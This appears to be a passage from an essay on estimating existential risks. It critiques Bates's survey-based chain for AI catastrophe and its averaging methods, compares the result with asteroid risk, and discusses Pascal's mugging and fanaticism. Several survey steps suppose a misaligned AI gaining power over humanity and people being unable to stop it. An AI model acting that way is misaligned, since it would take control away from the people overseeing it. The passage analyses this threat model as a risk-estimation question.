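The averages are enormous, yet there is a good chance that nobody else is out there. Most of that chance comes from uncertainty about how often chemistry turns into biology. Sandberg and colleagues gave this rate a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That width is a judgement, but the result depends on little else. Even with the most optimistic published figure for every other factor, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is 41%.

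Some people take the silent sky as evidence that civilizations tend to destroy themselves, and so that ours might too. Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much the silence should change each of their estimates. Depending on the kind of evidence, the median share of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of at most about two. The silence is therefore weak evidence about our own future. This would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about life's origin and development to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

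### The same method applied to AI

Alex Bates, the health economist, applied the method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), under the pen name Froolow. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents assumed that somebody had invented general AI and gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, with no deadline for the steps to happen.

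| Step, if the earlier ones hold | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use general AI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
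| It goes on to take power from practically all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |

(The third step is there because Bates wanted the risk from AI that is out of control, without the risk from people who misuse it.)

Bates then created 5,000 simulated chains. For each one, a computer picked one answer to each of the six questions, usually from different respondents, and multiplied them together. About half of the chains had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. The geometric mean was about 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original 18.7%.

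Low answers have such a large effect because no later step can make up for them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise that total even if it is certain.

The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Some readers had already objected strongly to the 1.6%.

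### A smaller example

An example with three steps illustrates the objection. Suppose a disaster happens only if all three steps occur, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%. If both values are equally likely and the steps are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Steps with a probability of 90% | Number of worlds | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
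| None | 1 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |

Seven of the eight worlds have a risk below 10%. The ordinary average (arithmetic mean) is 12.5%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the one very dangerous world. The geometric mean, which multiplies the eight risks and takes the eighth root, is 2.7%. Bates used a variant that averages the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives 3.2%.

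So it is true that we would probably be in a low-risk world. But what is the risk?

If we were placed in one of the eight worlds at random and had to bet on a disaster, the probability to use would be 12.5%, the arithmetic mean of the eight risks. That includes a one in eight chance of being in the worst world, where the risk is 72.9%. The law of total probability, which Ord and colleagues used to allow for flawed arguments, always gives this mean because it weights each world's risk by the chance of being in that world. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, used nuclear power plants to argue that if people are unsure what probability to give a single failure, and can't learn any more about it, they must use the mean to be logically consistent.

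One of Bates's readers used two coins to show what goes wrong otherwise. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. You win if both land heads, so your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, it is worth taking, because the true chance of winning is 25% and you gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

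### Why the method works for aliens

Sandberg and colleagues also used the arithmetic mean. They estimated the probability of an empty galaxy in each simulated case, then averaged the results. Using ranges changed the answer because the chance of emptiness is not proportional to the expected number of civilizations. Raising that number from 100 to 200 hardly changes the chance, while lowering it from 1 to 0.01 makes an empty galaxy much more likely.

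With AI, multiplying the probabilities of the steps already gives the probability people want to know. If the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the simulation can't change the mean. In the small example, each step averages 50%, so the mean is 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%.

Bates's data confirm this. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 chains was 9.65%. A reader predicted that multiplying the arithmetic means of the six answers would give almost the same figure, and Bates got 9.74% that way. The 18.7% was higher because Bates took the geometric mean of the odds within each step, which gives a lot of weight to answers near 100%. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from two choices about how to average.

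Bates replied that the geometric mean was only a weak preference and that the main point was the spread, which no single average can describe. For example, people have slightly fewer than two legs on average, but almost everyone has exactly two. Bates also pointed out that the contest had not required entrants to share its idea of probability. The reply is a fair defence of looking at the spread, but it doesn't make 1.6% the best estimate of the risk, which is how the essay's summary presents it.

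### When the geometric mean is useful

The case for using the geometric mean is stronger when the aim is to combine several people's opinions about the same question. On 856 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). This may be because people who know more tend to give more extreme answers, and the geometric mean gives those answers more weight.

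*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues against taking the geometric mean of the odds (also called "averaging log odds") even here. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the combined probability of each should be a third, but the geometric method gives 32.5% each, which adds up to 97.5%.

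A commenter there gave an example in the other direction. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and one says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replied with a case in which the outlier is right. Nine people think a virus with a particular genetic sequence is very unlikely to infect you, because long sequences are rare, but the tenth has looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. A formula that uses only the numbers can't distinguish a careless outlier from a well-informed one.

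We can't learn much about extinction from the record on Metaculus either. Under the scoring rules, forecasters lose very little when their probability for a rare event is wrong by a factor of ten, so a method can score well on ordinary questions and still be badly wrong about small risks.

### What the spread is good for

Bates is right that the spread can matter more than the average, because it shows what would be worth finding out. Suppose the disaster in the example with eight worlds would do $100 billion of damage, and a $10 billion safety measure would prevent it.

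| What people know | What they do | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arithmetic mean, 12.5% | Buy the measure | $10 billion |
| Only the geometric mean, 2.7% | Don't buy it | $12.5 billion |
| Which world they are in | Buy it only in the worst world | $4.6 billion |

Finding out which world they are in would save people $5.4 billion on average, so it would be worth paying up to that much for research that told them. But people who use the geometric mean before they find out make the wrong choice.

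Bates gave a similar example about a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by a certain Smith have a 50% chance, and all the others about 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, but until then 10% is still the right figure for working out what insurance is worth.

Bates thought the most useful things to learn about AI were whether alignment is easy and whether people could stop a system that had started to take power. The second question also accounts for most of the difference between the two groups of respondents. The self-described experts gave a 75.9% chance that people could not stop such a system, while the others thought the odds were roughly even.

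The spread also matters when a risk repeats. Suppose the risk per century is either 20% or zero, with even odds. The risk for the next century is the mean, 10%. Compounding 10% over ten centuries gives a 35% chance of survival, but the correct figure is 55%, because there is a 50% chance that there was never any danger and an 11% chance of surviving if there was. Each century that people survive makes the zero-risk case more likely, just as Jack learned about volcanoes from his record of eruptions.

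Bates's survey may not measure this kind of spread at all. One reader imagined two people who both say 50%. One is sure that the outcome depends on something like a coin flip. The other thinks that alignment is either very easy or practically impossible, and doesn't know which. Research could help the second person a lot and the first not at all, but their survey answers are identical. The simulated "worlds" combine different people's opinions, so even if half of these worlds have a risk below 3%, that doesn't show that there is a 50% chance of living in one.

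The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few low answers. When Bates left out the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. Another reader pointed to a 2021 survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk, in which all 44 respondents gave a figure above 1.6%. This didn't worry Bates, because nearly everyone in the new survey had also given a figure above 1.6%, and most researchers had been too confident about aliens before 2018. The comparison with aliens doesn't work well because, as noted above, that result didn't depend on taking a geometric mean.

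### When the steps rise and fall together

Independence is the other big assumption. Go back to the three steps, but suppose that they share a cause, so that all three are at 10% or all three are at 90%. There are now only two worlds, with risks of 0.1% and 72.9%, and the arithmetic mean is 36.5%, nearly three times as high as before. The geometric mean of the two risks is still exactly 2.7%, so it doesn't register the change at all. (The version with odds rises a little, to 4.9%.)

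The steps to an AI catastrophe could easily share causes. If AI is much more capable than people expect, companies will be more eager to use it, its mistakes will do more damage, and it will be harder to stop.

Picking each answer from a different person hides any such connection. A critic of the essay imagined two respondents. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, for a total of one in a million, and Bjorn gives each one 99%, for a total of 94%. Anyone who trusts them equally should say about 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from one of the two, the average falls to 2.6%, which is far from what either of them believes. It falls because nearly every set of six answers includes at least one 10% from Aida.

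Bates agreed that this was the most serious objection to the method, but thought the answers were independent enough. The answers were more closely related than chance would explain, but mostly because of the question of whether alignment is hard. Bates also merged some closely connected steps and found that low-risk chains were still common.

A more direct test is to keep each respondent's six answers together. When Bates did this at another reader's suggestion, the arithmetic mean of the totals was about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the mixed chains. A few missing answers may explain a little of the difference. The geometric mean rose much less, from 1.6% to 2.3%.

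Which figure is better depends on why the answers are correlated. If some people are pessimistic by temperament and rate every step too high, mixing the answers may cancel out some of their mistakes. If they are pessimistic because they expect much more powerful AI, the correlation is real and mixing discards it. I find the second explanation more plausible for most respondents. If so, the survey supports a figure closer to 17% than to 10%, though it reflects only the opinions of 42 people who were interested enough in the subject to answer.

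### More than one way to fail

Giving every number a range doesn't help if the model leaves out part of the problem. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether a model has the right steps and connections. Bates's chain has only one path to disaster, and every step on it has to happen.

Suppose the example with eight independent worlds also includes a second, unrelated path to disaster, with a 5% risk in every world. The mean rises only from 12.5% to 16.9%, but four of the eight worlds used to have a risk below 1%, and now none has a risk below 5%. The assumption that there is only one path therefore matters much more to the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world than it does to the mean.

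Using the geometric mean as the estimate makes any outcome that requires a chain of uncertain steps look unlikely, whether that outcome is disaster or survival. If survival requires three uncertain steps, as in some pessimistic accounts of AI, the same numbers give a mean chance of survival of 12.5% and a geometric mean of 2.7%. Anyone who prefers the geometric mean would then have to conclude that the risk is over 97%.

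Bates replied that a good model should multiply and add probabilities wherever the real world requires it, and that critics who thought the chain was wrong should publish their own. That is reasonable, and few of them had done so. Bates changed one part of the structure in a 2023 follow-up essay.

The original chain was about whether an AI catastrophe ever happens, while the follow-up is about whether it happens first. Bates describes a race between three possible events: an AI catastrophe, a complete solution to the alignment problem, and some other disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a lasting world dictatorship. Out-of-control AI can no longer destroy humanity if researchers solve alignment first or if something else has already destroyed humanity.

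To isolate the effect of the new structure, Bates fixed the probability of each step at its average and varied only the dates, which came from the same survey. The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. The starting figure is close to the arithmetic mean of the earlier simulation and far from 1.6%. The risk fell because respondents disagreed about timing. Their median date for solving alignment was 2060, slightly later than their median date for a catastrophe, in the mid-2050s. A model that used only those two dates would always have alignment solved too late, but about a fifth of respondents expected it to be solved before a catastrophe.

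This was an improvement, but it doesn't mean that better models will generally give lower risks. Adding other events that could happen first can only reduce the estimated risk from AI, while adding other paths to an AI catastrophe would raise it. Part of the reduction also comes from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. Bates also assumed that a solution to alignment would arrive all at once and remove the danger entirely, which the essay acknowledges is a simplification.

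In the model, inventing general AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, because researchers have longer to work on alignment. The new structure would make less difference with the much earlier dates that most forecasters now expect.

### The same treatment for asteroids

Asteroid researchers already use ranges. A NASA model that Mathias helped develop generates thousands of impact scenarios from uncertain values and calculates the damage in each. But nobody knows what range to use for the last steps.

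The chance that an asteroid wider than 1 km hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such an impact ending humanity is equally likely to be any of four values.

| Chance that the impact ends humanity | Extinction risk, next century |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 in 120 million |
| 1% | 1 in 12 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1.2 million |

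The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 4.3 million, and 90% of it comes from the bottom row. If the highest value is 50% instead of 10%, the mean rises to about 1 in 940,000, close to Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets. If the lowest value is one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the mean hardly moves. The estimated risk therefore depends almost entirely on how bad the worst plausible case is, rather than on what is most likely to happen after an impact.

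Uncertainty about the impact itself matters less. If there is an even chance that the surveys have missed more asteroids and the impact risk is really 1 in 45,000, the mean risk less than doubles.

Estimates of deaths have a similar weakness. The National Academies quoted a model with 91 expected deaths a year from asteroids, about half of them from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. The model set the threshold for such a catastrophe well below the best estimate at the time, which was 3 km, so much of the total depends on a deliberately pessimistic assumption. Asteroid models can also leave out paths to harm. Baum gives the example of an asteroid explosion that sets off a nuclear war, a path that could make much smaller and more common asteroids dangerous.

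Comparing the two hazards requires using the same kind of average for both. With arithmetic means, the AI risk from Bates's mixed chains is about 400,000 times the risk in the asteroid example. With geometric means, the asteroid risk falls to 1 in 38 million and the ratio is about 600,000. These ratios are very rough, because the AI figure has no deadline, assumes that general AI exists, and includes a permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

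Comparing the geometric mean for AI with the arithmetic mean for asteroids would lower the ratio to about 70,000. This mistake is easy to make when the two figures come from different papers, but AI would still rank far above asteroids.

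## Should tiny probabilities of enormous losses guide action?

Even with better estimates, people would still have to decide how to act on them. Multiplying the chance of extinction by the number of lives at stake, including future generations, can give a huge expected loss even when the probability is tiny. Many people distrust this kind of calculation and compare it to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a man who relies on it hands his wallet to an obvious liar. Critics often make this comparison about AI risk, but it applies at least as well to cosmic hazards, which are far less likely.

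### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. That number is vastly larger than 3^^^3, which is itself a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes tall. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But unless the chance that he is telling the truth is about as small as 3^^^^3 is large, refusing him leads to an enormous number of expected deaths.

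Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that calculated strictly and had no instinct to dismiss the stranger. One standard way to assign starting probabilities gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest full description is. But the enormous number 3^^^^3 takes only six characters to write, so a slightly longer description can make the stakes unimaginably larger while making the hypothesis only slightly less probable.

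Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. In return he promises to come back tomorrow and extend Pascal's life by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected gain in days is

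(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99

Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

The mugger's trick works because Pascal puts no upper limit on value and the mugger chooses what reward to promise after hearing how likely Pascal thinks he is to deliver it. If the wallet is worth *c* and that probability is *p*, any promise larger than *c* ÷ *p* makes the deal look good. Nothing in the story is infinite, so the usual objections to Pascal's original wager, which involved an eternity in heaven, don't apply.

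Balfour's 2021 version, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic with a threat to humanity's future. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so Pascal's descendant could save the world by buying the stranger a pint of it.

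### Should extravagant claims get less credence?

The natural reply is that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promises get bigger. At first he does, giving a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times his money but a much lower chance of getting 2,000 times, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. To block the mugging, his credence has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Such a steep drop is plausible for money but less obvious for magic, since someone who can conjure up a quadrillion happy days could presumably manage a quintillion.

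According to *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason why credence should fall as fast as the claimed stakes rise. If *N* people depend on one person's choice, at most about one person in *N* can be the one choosing, so the probability that you are that person should start at around 1 in *N*. The expected number of lives at stake then stays at about one, however large *N* is. Yudkowsky objected that this makes some claims impossible to believe on any evidence. Even if the stranger tore open the sky to demonstrate his powers, someone who had started at 1 in 3^^^^3 would still have to dismiss him. The penalty also doesn't obviously apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the extra days to Pascal himself.

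Holden Karnofsky argued on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2011 that people should not take estimates of expected value literally, even unbiased ones. To see why in a simple model, suppose the true benefits of projects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the typical error in an estimate is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of *X* should then be corrected to *X* ÷ (1 + *X*²). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, 10 to about 0.1, and 1,000 to about 0.001, so the project with the largest estimate ends up worth the least. This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes enormous effects practically impossible from the start. Asteroid sizes don't follow a bell curve, and large asteroids, though rare, are much more common than one fitted to the small asteroids would suggest.

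Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give a "many muggers" reply. For all Pascal knows, some other being will reward him just as lavishly for keeping his wallet, so the two possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky had already pointed out that they must cancel exactly, because with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance would determine the choice. A commenter on his post gave a reason to expect an imbalance, which is that people do what they say more often than chance would predict.

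None of these replies changes the comparison between AI and cosmic hazards much. Hanson's penalty lowers the probability that your five dollars will save humanity, but not the probability that humanity is in danger. Cancellation hardly affects asteroid surveys, because there is no equally plausible way for a telescope to cause an impact. It may matter more for AI, where safety research could also help companies build powerful systems sooner.

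### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Philosophers call someone who accepts the mugger's logic in general a fanatic, meaning a person who holds that any chance of a large enough gain, however tiny, beats a guaranteed modest one. In *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020, published in *Ethics* in 2022), Wilkinson argues that this view is less absurd than the alternatives. In one example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson's own intuition is that the donor should save the person.

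Wilkinson distrusts intuitions about small probabilities, with good reason. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict whether fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a strong argument against ignoring a 1% risk, but a weaker one for caring about a risk of 1 in 10^100, because people could be wrong to ignore the first and still be right to ignore the second.

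The main case for fanaticism rests on the difficulty of avoiding it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and she dies that night.

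Each swap looked like an excellent deal, yet the whole series was a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must accept one of three unwelcome conclusions. (They call fanaticism "recklessness".)

| Type of theory | Response to the devil | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Makes all the swaps | Gives up any certain good for a minute chance; puts any chance of an infinite reward above every finite one |
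| Timid | Refuses some swap, however large the prize | Lets distant events affect present choices; can be absurdly cautious; still favours some long shots |
| Non-transitive | Approves of each swap but not of the whole series | Allows A to beat B and B to beat C without A beating C |

Reckless theories create a problem for anyone who uses fanaticism to defend work on AI or asteroids. If any chance of an infinite reward beats every finite good, a consistent fanatic might have to neglect both and pursue whichever religion or speculative physics offers the best chance of an infinite reward. Gambles with no finite expected value are also a problem for reckless theories. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Under a reckless theory, the player should swap their winnings for another go, however much they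 have won.

Timid theories have stranger implications. If there is a ceiling on how good the world can be, the value of helping people today depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas note that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then count for almost nothing if wonderful things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. Wilkinson similarly objects that a donor might have to study ancient Egyptian history before choosing a charity, even though the donor cannot affect ancient Egyptians.

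This defence of fanaticism isn't secure either. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither the argument from distant events nor a related argument of Wilkinson's persuasive, because the general principles behind them also conflict with fanaticism. Restricting the principles can rescue the arguments, but a critic can then ask what justifies those particular restrictions.

Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are strongest against timidity about losses. A person who is timid in this way will sometimes accept an arbitrarily large increase in the amount of suffering at stake to make that suffering very slightly less likely. It is easier to believe that a trillionth happy year adds little value than that a trillionth year of agony adds little harm.

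### Bounded value and risk aversion

Putting a limit on value is still the simplest way to justify refusing the mugger. If nothing can be worth more than a trillion times the contents of Pascal's wallet, a promise with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of coming true is worth at most a ten-thousandth of the wallet. The standard axioms of expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, also imply that utility has a limit, as Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*.

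Kosonen nevertheless finds a limit on value implausible in ethics. It implies that, for some large number of people, saving them for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which 10 billion years of happy life is already close to the limit and a fair coin decides the outcome. Option A gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A theory with a limit can prefer A, because the extra second of misery in B can outweigh all the extra happy years.

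For the risks compared here, a limit on how much a loss can count mostly weakens arguments that depend on the distant future. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is 80 million expected deaths. To make that unimportant, the limit would have to be so low that losing 8 billion people counted as hardly worse than losing a few million.

Risk aversion, the preference for a safe option over a gamble with the same average result, gives less weight to tiny chances of enormous gains but more weight to tiny chances of enormous losses. It therefore can't justify ignoring those losses, as it often seems to. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, people adjust probabilities according to how cautious they are. A cautious person might, for example, square the chance of doing at least as well as a given result.

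| Gamble | Expected value | Value to the cautious person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of gaining 1,000 | +10 | +0.1 |
| 1% chance of losing 1,000 | −10 | −19.9 |

In the second row, the person has a 99% chance of avoiding the loss, which squaring reduces to 98.01%, so the 1% risk gets nearly double its normal weight. Only someone who liked taking risks with disasters would give a small chance of disaster less weight than expected value does. Even for gains, this kind of caution doesn't stop the mugger, because squaring 1 in 10 quadrillion gives 1 in 10^32, and he can promise more than 10^32 days.

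Another argument depends on how many gambles people take. Maximizing expected value is usually a good policy because luck evens out over many decisions. But the philosopher Bradley Monton points out that each person lives only once and makes a limited number of choices. If Pascal accepted a similar offer every day for 80 years, he would have about a 1 in 340 billion chance of ever being paid. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and countless people make decisions that affect it. This reply gives only limited support for accepting the mugger's offer, because even if all 8 billion people accepted one every day for 80 years, and the offers were independent, there would be only about a 2% chance that any of them paid out. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, makes the more modest claim that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering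 a long series of decisions, would want to maximize expected value throughout. That claim is convincing when the series is long enough for some of the gambles to succeed.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who always maximize expected utility can end up needlessly poor and close to death, with high probability. The proposal goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in the early eighteenth century, and its supporters have never agreed on a threshold. Kosonen reports three:

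- Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies on a given day, because reasonable people ignore it.
- Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's.
- Monton's own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting 50 tails in a row, and he thinks other people may reasonably choose differently.

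Under all three thresholds, we would ignore Bostrom's mugger but not Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI. Ord's 1 in a million estimate for asteroids and comets is low enough to ignore under Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but not under Monton's. His estimate for all natural hazards together equals Buffon's threshold.

The worst difficulty with ignoring risks below a threshold is deciding which probability to compare with it. Suppose a government ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and a cosmic hazard has a 1 in 100 million chance of ending humanity each year. The risk over one year is a hundred times too small to count, but over a century it comes to one in a million and reaches the threshold. Over the billion years or so that the Earth may remain habitable, the hazard is practically certain to happen. Whether the government ignores the hazard therefore depends on the period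 it chooses, even though the annual risk is the same.

A large risk can also be divided into pieces small enough to ignore. If a 10% risk from AI were spread evenly over a century, the chance of a catastrophe in any particular hour would be about 1 in 9 million. Kosonen's example is an asteroid that ends humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. She sees no privileged way to divide up the possibilities, and without one, the rule of ignoring tiny probabilities gives no definite answer.

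Risks from different hazards can also add up. A thousand unrelated hazards, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of ending humanity this century, produce a combined risk of 1 in 2,000. The government would ignore each hazard individually, even though the combined risk is 500 times its threshold. Pruss (2022) describes a similar case with prizes instead of hazards, in which a machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number and pays the player that many dollars. If the largest number is 2 million, the average prize is about $1 million, but each prize has a probability below one in a million. Someone who ignored all outcomes that unlikely would see no reason to play.

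One possible answer is to judge a whole policy instead of a single occasion. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seatbelts. The danger on one drive is tiny, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so wearing a seatbelt reflects a general commitment to reducing the larger risk. A lifetime is an obvious period for drivers to choose, but humanity has no agreed lifetime, and a government has no better reason to pick a century than a decade. Expected value avoids this problem because protection over a hundred separate years is worth practically the same in total as protection over one century.

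A more careful rule, tail discounting, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to the threshold probability. Dividing an outcome more finely doesn't change its place in the ranking, so the rule avoids the calendar problem. But Kosonen shows that if there is a reasonable chance of a future worse than extinction, perhaps one full of suffering, extinction isn't at the extreme end and counts in full even at 1 in 100 million. If nothing worse were possible, the rule would ignore extinction at that probability. Under this rule, whether to pay for an asteroid survey would depend on the unrelated probability of a dystopia.

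Other versions can rank an option higher even though it is worse in every respect that matters. In Kosonen's example, two space programmes cost the same, and without either, humanity will last another billion years.

| Chance | Programme 1: humanity lasts | Programme 2: humanity lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
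| 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is never worse than Programme 2, and in the second row it is much better. Now suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and the rule compares each programme separately with doing nothing. The rule ignores Programme 1's 2% chance of reaching 5 billion years, which leaves a 3% chance of 2 billion. Programme 2's 4% chance of 2 billion is above the threshold, so the rule ranks Programme 2 higher.

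*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel 2023) argues that repairs of this kind either lead to verdicts as fanatical as those they were meant to avoid or produce circular preferences. Beckstead and Thomas add that a threshold doesn't remove long shots. With a cut-off at 1 in 100,000, a chance just above it can outweigh any certain good if the prize is large enough. Ignoring tiny probabilities is a sensible habit for people with limited time, but as an exact principle it is a poor guide to the rare hazards for which a government would most want to use it.

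### The chance of making a difference

An AI risk of 1% is not tiny by anyone's threshold. A critic who accepts that figure can still object that any one person has only a minute chance of preventing the catastrophe. That objection is separate from the size of the risk, and it also applies to asteroids.

Kosonen calculates the chance that a $10,000 donation averts a catastrophe within the next hundred years. For asteroids, she starts with a 1 in 150 million chance of an undiscovered object at least 10 km wide hitting the Earth, and a 1% chance that it causes extinction. Finding almost all such objects would cost at most $1.2 billion, and she assumes that a warning would cut the extinction risk by 5%. For AI, she uses a deliberately low 0.1% risk and assumes that $1 billion would reduce it by a hundredth. The last column shows the calculated effect of the whole programme.

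| Programme | Chance that $10,000 averts the catastrophe | Chance that the whole programme does |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection, $1.2 billion | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 1 in 300 billion |
| Pandemic prevention, $250 billion | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million |
| AI safety, $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

By Monton's threshold, the donor should count the AI donation and ignore the asteroid one. But if the donor gave about $170,000 to asteroid detection, the chance would cross the threshold. The threshold therefore implies that seventeen people who each gave $10,000 would be wasting their money, while one person who gave the same total would not. This is the same problem as the calendar one, with donors in place of years.

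In other parts of life, people accept small chances of making a difference. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares work on such causes with voting, which hardly anyone regards as a mugging. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $100 to each of 50 million people. The expected value of the vote to the public is then $500. If all the voters on one side didn't vote because each vote was unlikely to matter, they would lose an election they could have won.

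Kosonen imagines that an asteroid is heading for the Earth and that many people each have a cheap defence that will probably fail. If each defence has a 1 in 2 million chance of working and 10 million people launch one, the Earth has a better than 99% chance of survival. But if everyone ignores probabilities below one in a million, nobody launches. She concludes that people should sometimes consider what they can achieve together, and that discounting small probabilities therefore doesn't defeat the case for reducing existential risk.

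Under *Summary*, a forum post about her argument, one commenter asks why anyone should care about this collective probability. A person can't choose what everybody else does, and a utilitarian would normally compare only the available options. That is a fair objection to adding a collective rule, but someone who multiplies the chance by the stakes doesn't need such a rule to justify launching a defence. The example is a bigger problem for the threshold, under which no individual would launch one.

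The collective argument also supports work on AI risk much more than work on asteroids. By Kosonen's figures, the whole AI programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is above a one-in-a-million threshold. The entire asteroid programme has a 1 in 300 billion chance, which is far below it however many donors contribute, though earlier surveys had more asteroids left to find. Voting is like the AI case because the voters together are certain to decide the election.

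The analogy with voting is weak in one respect, because political scientists can estimate the chance of a tied vote from polls and past results, while nobody has comparable evidence that $1 billion would reduce the risk from AI by a hundredth, or even at all. A small chance can be worth acting on, as the voting example shows, but a donor still needs some reason to believe the one-hundredth figure.

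### When the risk comes from a speculative model

The case is harder when the estimate of AI risk depends on a theory that the forecaster doubts. Suppose someone thinks the usual arguments about AI are almost certainly wrong, but thinks there is a 2% chance that a model in which the risk of extinction is 50% is correct. If the risk is negligible otherwise, the overall risk is 1%. That is the correct average, for the same reasons as in the case of Bates's simulated worlds. A sceptic may still feel that 1% seems respectable only because it doesn't show how little the forecaster believes in the model.

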